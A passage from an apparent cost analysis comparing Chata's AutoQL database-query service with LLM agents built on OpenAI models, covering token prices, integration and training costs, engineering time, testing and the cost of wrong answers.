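Any fixed percentage also goes out of date quickly as prices fall. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July, to $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens. The six-call agent would have cost about $5,700 a month before the cut, $1,140 after it, and $540 with GPT-6 Luna by late September. A rival system whose own cost stayed the same would have gone from 0.2% of the agent's cost in early July to about 2% in September. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced models that use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, which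 could lower costs further.

Customers that use an agent to call AutoQL pay for both. Suppose the agent makes two calls to GPT-6 Sol, one to word the question and one to write up the result, with a combined 2,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. This adds $1,000 a month to AutoQL's $5,000. The resulting $6,000 is well below the $10,800 that an agent exploring the database itself costs, but slightly above the $5,850 that agent costs with caching.

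### Costs outside both bills

The comparison so far covers only usage charges. Chata must also train a model for each customer, and its published starting price covers only a trial or a small model. Chata doesn't publish a price for the later stage in *Integrator Services* that extends the model to the whole database. Meetings through the end of the pilot take about eight hours of the customer's time, plus time for testing.

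Token charges don't cover the work of building an LLM system, or its chat window, access controls, logs and an engineer to fix problems. AutoQL includes much of this. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spent 40 hours a month on the LLM system, that would add $4,000. With one GPT-6 Sol call per question, the total would be $5,300 a month, slightly more than AutoQL's usage charge.

Database changes cost money with both AutoQL and an LLM agent. When a firm adds a column for refunds, AutoQL can't use it until Chata updates the model. Chata says in *Initial Database Connection* that such changes are easy to add if it has access to a development copy of the database, but its public prices don't show whether customers pay extra for them. An LLM agent needs no such update, but someone still has to revise its definition of "revenue".

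Both systems also need testing. If an analyst takes ten minutes to work out each of 300 test answers, the test takes 50 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $5,000, as much as a month of questions to AutoQL. The customer would need to repeat at least part of the test after Chata retrains its model or an LLM provider replaces one of its models.

Mistakes could cost more than everything else. If an unnoticed wrong figure costs $500 on average, as in the earlier example, a system that makes one more such error per 1,000 questions than its competitor costs the firm an extra $50,000 a month. That is more than the gap between the cheapest and most expensive LLM systems in the table.
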